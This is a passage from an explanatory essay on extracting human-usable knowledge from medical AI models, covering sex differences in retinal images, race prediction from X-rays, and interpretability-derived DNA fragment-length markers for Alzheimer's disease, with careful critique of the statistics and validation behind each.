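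All nine differences shrank, on average by about three quarters. This is expected when a small sample decides which ideas are kept, because differences that are large by chance are more likely to be selected. Anyone who had stopped after the first 100 images would have concluded that men have larger optic discs and overestimated the vessel differences by a factor of three or four.

The five confirmed differences are also weaker evidence than they look. Three of them (branching points, branches and total length) measure much the same thing. The published *p*-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That is legitimate because the researchers made their predictions beforehand, but two-sided tests would double the values, leaving only three below 0.05. The 500 images seem to come from 367 people, so some people contributed both eyes, which the tests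 treated as independent.

Work by another group, Yamashita and colleagues, supports at least one of the findings. Their paper *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, which prompted the letter, compared about 40 measurements that eye doctors already knew how to make. A later related paper, *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, summarises the sex differences in young adults. Women's retinas were brighter in green and blue light, which fits the darker area around the disc that Oruc's group found in men. Women also had more oval discs and an upper artery that ran closer to the fovea.

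Yamashita and colleagues identified patients' sex with 77.9% accuracy by combining their measurements, without a network. Delavari and colleagues object that testing so many measurements on one set of images, without correction, makes false positives more likely. Even so, the result suggests that people could have found much of this with a ruler and ordinary statistics if they had had a reason to look. Yamashita and colleagues called the patient's sex a "new theme proposed by AI", and perhaps the network was most useful for showing that there was something to find.

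### Teaching the difference to people

Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with retinal images. Participants first did 100 trials, in each of which they saw a male and a female retina side by side and tried to pick the male one. They then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short illustrated presentation of the differences and 50 practice pairs with the right answer shown after each. Then they did another 100 trials without feedback.

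| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Both groups started out doing no better than guessing and improved by about 14 percentage points. Their answers were checked against the patients' actual sex, whereas the grandmasters' answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's. There were also enough participants that the gain is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001).

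The study had no control group, though, so the practice pairs alone could have taught people something. By Michie's criterion, the comparison should be with people who saw the 50 pairs and their answers but not the presentation. There is some reason to suspect that practice mattered. An ideal observer using only the confirmed differences, at the sizes measured in the 400 images, would pick the male eye about 62% of the time. This estimate counts the three overlapping vessel measurements as one cue and treats the cues as independent. The participants did slightly better. They may have picked up other cues from the practice pairs, or the test pairs may have been easier than average.

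A network's AUC is also the score it would get at picking the male eye from a pair, so it can be compared directly with people's scores. People ended up at 66%, about level with the small network that had inspired the hypotheses. Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with people having learned everything the researchers had extracted from the network. But equal scores don't show that people and the network used the same features. People also scored far below Poplin and colleagues' 97%, and most of what the best network detected in retinal images remains unexplained.

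The ophthalmologists' years of experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to an older study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job that normally takes long practice. Novices did about as well as professionals once researchers had identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it. Finding the rule was the hard part, as it was with the strategy of accepting three losses.

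Oruc's group chose sex as the trait to identify from eye images because nearly every medical dataset records it, even though doctors can learn it by asking. The group has since moved on to eyes damaged by diabetes. One of the main aims was to find out whether the disease looks different in women and men, according to the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes-related blindness risk prevention* (2026). *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that the heat maps highlighted the central retina in women with the disease, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men.

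That is still only a hypothesis, as in the second of the four phases. The network's task was to identify the patients' sex, and healthy retinas already differ between the sexes, so a difference in the heat maps might have nothing to do with diabetes. To find out, the researchers would need to measure the same features in healthy and diseased eyes of both sexes and see whether the disease changes them differently in men and women.

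### Race in X-rays

Researchers have made less progress with X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, and performance held up on images from other hospitals. Radiologists know of no sign in these images that would let them predict race.

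The researchers tested the obvious explanations, and none was sufficient. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while the mix of diseases and the density of breast tissue each reached 0.61. To test bone density, they removed the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows up, and this made little difference. No single region of the body accounted for the result.

They also filtered the images to remove either the fine detail or the broad shapes. The networks could still identify race in some images so degraded that a person could not tell they were X-rays. The information the networks use seems to be spread across the whole image and to exist at several scales.

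Ruling out each explanation separately leaves open the possibility that the networks combine many weak cues. If the cues are independent and their scores follow a bell curve, the networks would need about 45 cues as strong as breast density to reach an AUC of 0.97. A handful of familiar medical differences would not be enough. Hundreds of slight differences in texture or contrast might be, but a radiologist could not learn a list that long.

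Some of the cues may come from how hospital staff take and process the images, not only from patients' bodies. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) found that these technical settings affect networks' predictions of race in two widely used X-ray collections, partly because the settings differ between groups of patients in the original data.

Testing a network on new patients can miss its reliance on an accidental cue. A network that relies on features of one hospital's scanner will fail on images from elsewhere. But if hospitals across a country tend to X-ray one group of patients in a different position or with different equipment, the new images will contain the same cue and the network will pass. The new patients need to differ from the old ones in whatever might be producing the pattern, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows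 what that is.

The networks' accuracy shows that the images contain information about self-reported race, but nobody appears to have found a feature that explains most of that accuracy yet, or taught a radiologist to see one. There may not be a single feature to find, because self-reported race is a social category that overlaps with ancestry, income, medical care and much else.

### Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA

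Researchers working with blood have extracted a feature but don't yet know whether it is real. When cells die, their DNA breaks up and some of the pieces enter the bloodstream. DNA in a cell is wound around small protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes mostly cut the exposed stretches between them, so some lengths are more common than others. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that about 147 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) wrap around the spool and another protein protects about 20 more. The most common length in blood is therefore about 167 base pairs. Fragments from tumours tend to be shorter.

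DNA also carries methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The pattern of tags varies between types of cell, so it can show which type a DNA fragment came from. Researchers had already used these patterns to look for brain disease. *Circulating Cell-Free DNA Methylation Profiles Enable Disease-Specific Detection*, a 2025 preprint, used the tags to trace fragments in blood to six types of nervous system cell.

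The company Prima Mente trained a large network called Pleiades on both kinds of information. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes training data of 1.9 trillion tokens, each a letter of DNA or a methyl tag. The network learned mainly by predicting the next token, much as language models do. Prima Mente then added a classifier that combines the network's activations for a person's many fragments and predicts whether the person has Alzheimer's disease. The company trained the classifier on blood from 81 people in Oxford, about half of them patients and the rest controls well matched for age and sex.

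In January 2026, Prima Mente and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting neural networks, reported what the classifier depended on. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes two steps, both similar to methods researchers had tried on chess networks. Probes showed that Pleiades' last layer contained accurate information about each fragment's methylation and length, but less about its place in the genome. A sparse autoencoder then separated the activations into features, and attribution picked out nine that accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

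The researchers had expected methylation to matter most. They looked more closely and found that the network's activations trace a U-shaped curve as fragment length increases, with changes in curvature near certain lengths, including 167. These changes are hard to interpret because their report describes the curvature near 167 as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

### Eleven measurements and 25 people

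A better test was whether fragment length could identify patients without Pleiades. Goodfire chose 354 regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types, and calculated seven statistics for each region, such as the median fragment length and the share of fragments too short to wrap fully around a nucleosome. This gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate measurements for each of only 81 people.

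With so many candidates, some measurements will separate patients from controls by chance. The researchers drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept only the measurements that proved useful in at least 90 of them, which left 11. Resampling removes measurements that depend on one or two unusual people. But a measurement that differs by chance between patients and controls across all 81 people will also differ in most of the resamples, so it can only be ruled out by testing new people.

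The new group was 25 participants in a separate study, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. The table shows how well simple classifiers performed on the new group.

| Measurements used | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

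Fragment length did better than guessing, though the lower end of the interval is only slightly above chance. The claim that it generalises better than methylation is less secure. If the two results came from separate groups of people, the gap of 0.23 would be about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. They came from the same 25 people, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but Goodfire reports no test of the difference.

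The classifier did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51). This mildly encouraging result suggests that the pattern is not just a sign of dying brain cells in general. But other illnesses also alter the fragments. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis* (2026) used fragment patterns to detect early liver disease. A useful test for Alzheimer's would have to work in old people with several conditions at once.

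### Whether the signal is new, and whether it is Alzheimer's

Researchers had looked at DNA fragment length in Alzheimer's disease before Goodfire did, but it is broadly fair for Goodfire to present it as a new class of marker whose systematic use nobody had explored. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review, describes an exploratory study in which patients had less DNA than healthy older people at the usual peak of about 166 base pairs and at another peak near 500. By contrast, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found median lengths of 167 and 165 base pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.45).

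The second study's result is compatible with Goodfire's because the two measured different things. Before training the simple classifier, Goodfire replaced each measurement with its rank among all the regions in the same person. If every fragment in someone's blood were ten base pairs shorter, the ranks of the median lengths would stay the same. Much of the proposed signal therefore comes from which regions of the genome have relatively short fragments, rather than from whether patients have shorter fragments overall. Someone who had read only that fragment length predicts Alzheimer's could easily test overall length instead of this regional pattern.

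Ranking also gives some protection against accidental cues, which are common in blood. The review describes an experiment in which the proportion of short fragments rose within half an hour of a meal and fell again after two hours. If patients and controls had given blood at different times of day, a network might have learned to detect who had just eaten. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a study of 1,446 people, found that fragment sizes also change with age. Ranks cancel out a shift that affects every region equally, but a meal or ageing may affect some regions more than others, because both change which cells the DNA comes from.

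Goodfire acknowledges that its methods show what drives a model's predictions, but not whether that is the disease or something about how the data were collected. Vinuesa and colleagues recommend combining explanations with causal methods for this reason. A causal account would have to explain what happens in the brain or immune system of a person with Alzheimer's to change how enzymes cut DNA in those regions. The 11 measurements involve both nerve cells and immune cells. Some lie near genes already linked to the disease, but that is to be expected with hundreds of regions to choose from.

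It is also unclear how much Pleiades was needed. Cancer researchers had used fragment length for years, and a statistician could have calculated the same seven statistics without training a seven-billion-parameter network. Goodfire claims only that interpretation helped it decide which of many possible signals to test first. The trade publication GEN reports an 89% success rate for Pleiades on early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, but that figure is for the whole network, so it is little help in judging whether the length signal is sound.

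In January, Goodfire wrote that validation in larger groups was under way. Neither the two companies nor anyone else seems to have published results since. Researchers could run a straightforward test by fixing the 11 measurements and their weights in advance, collecting blood from everyone under the same conditions, and including people with other diseases of old age. With 200 patients and 200 controls, a true AUC of 0.78 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.83, narrow enough to show whether the signal is worth pursuing.
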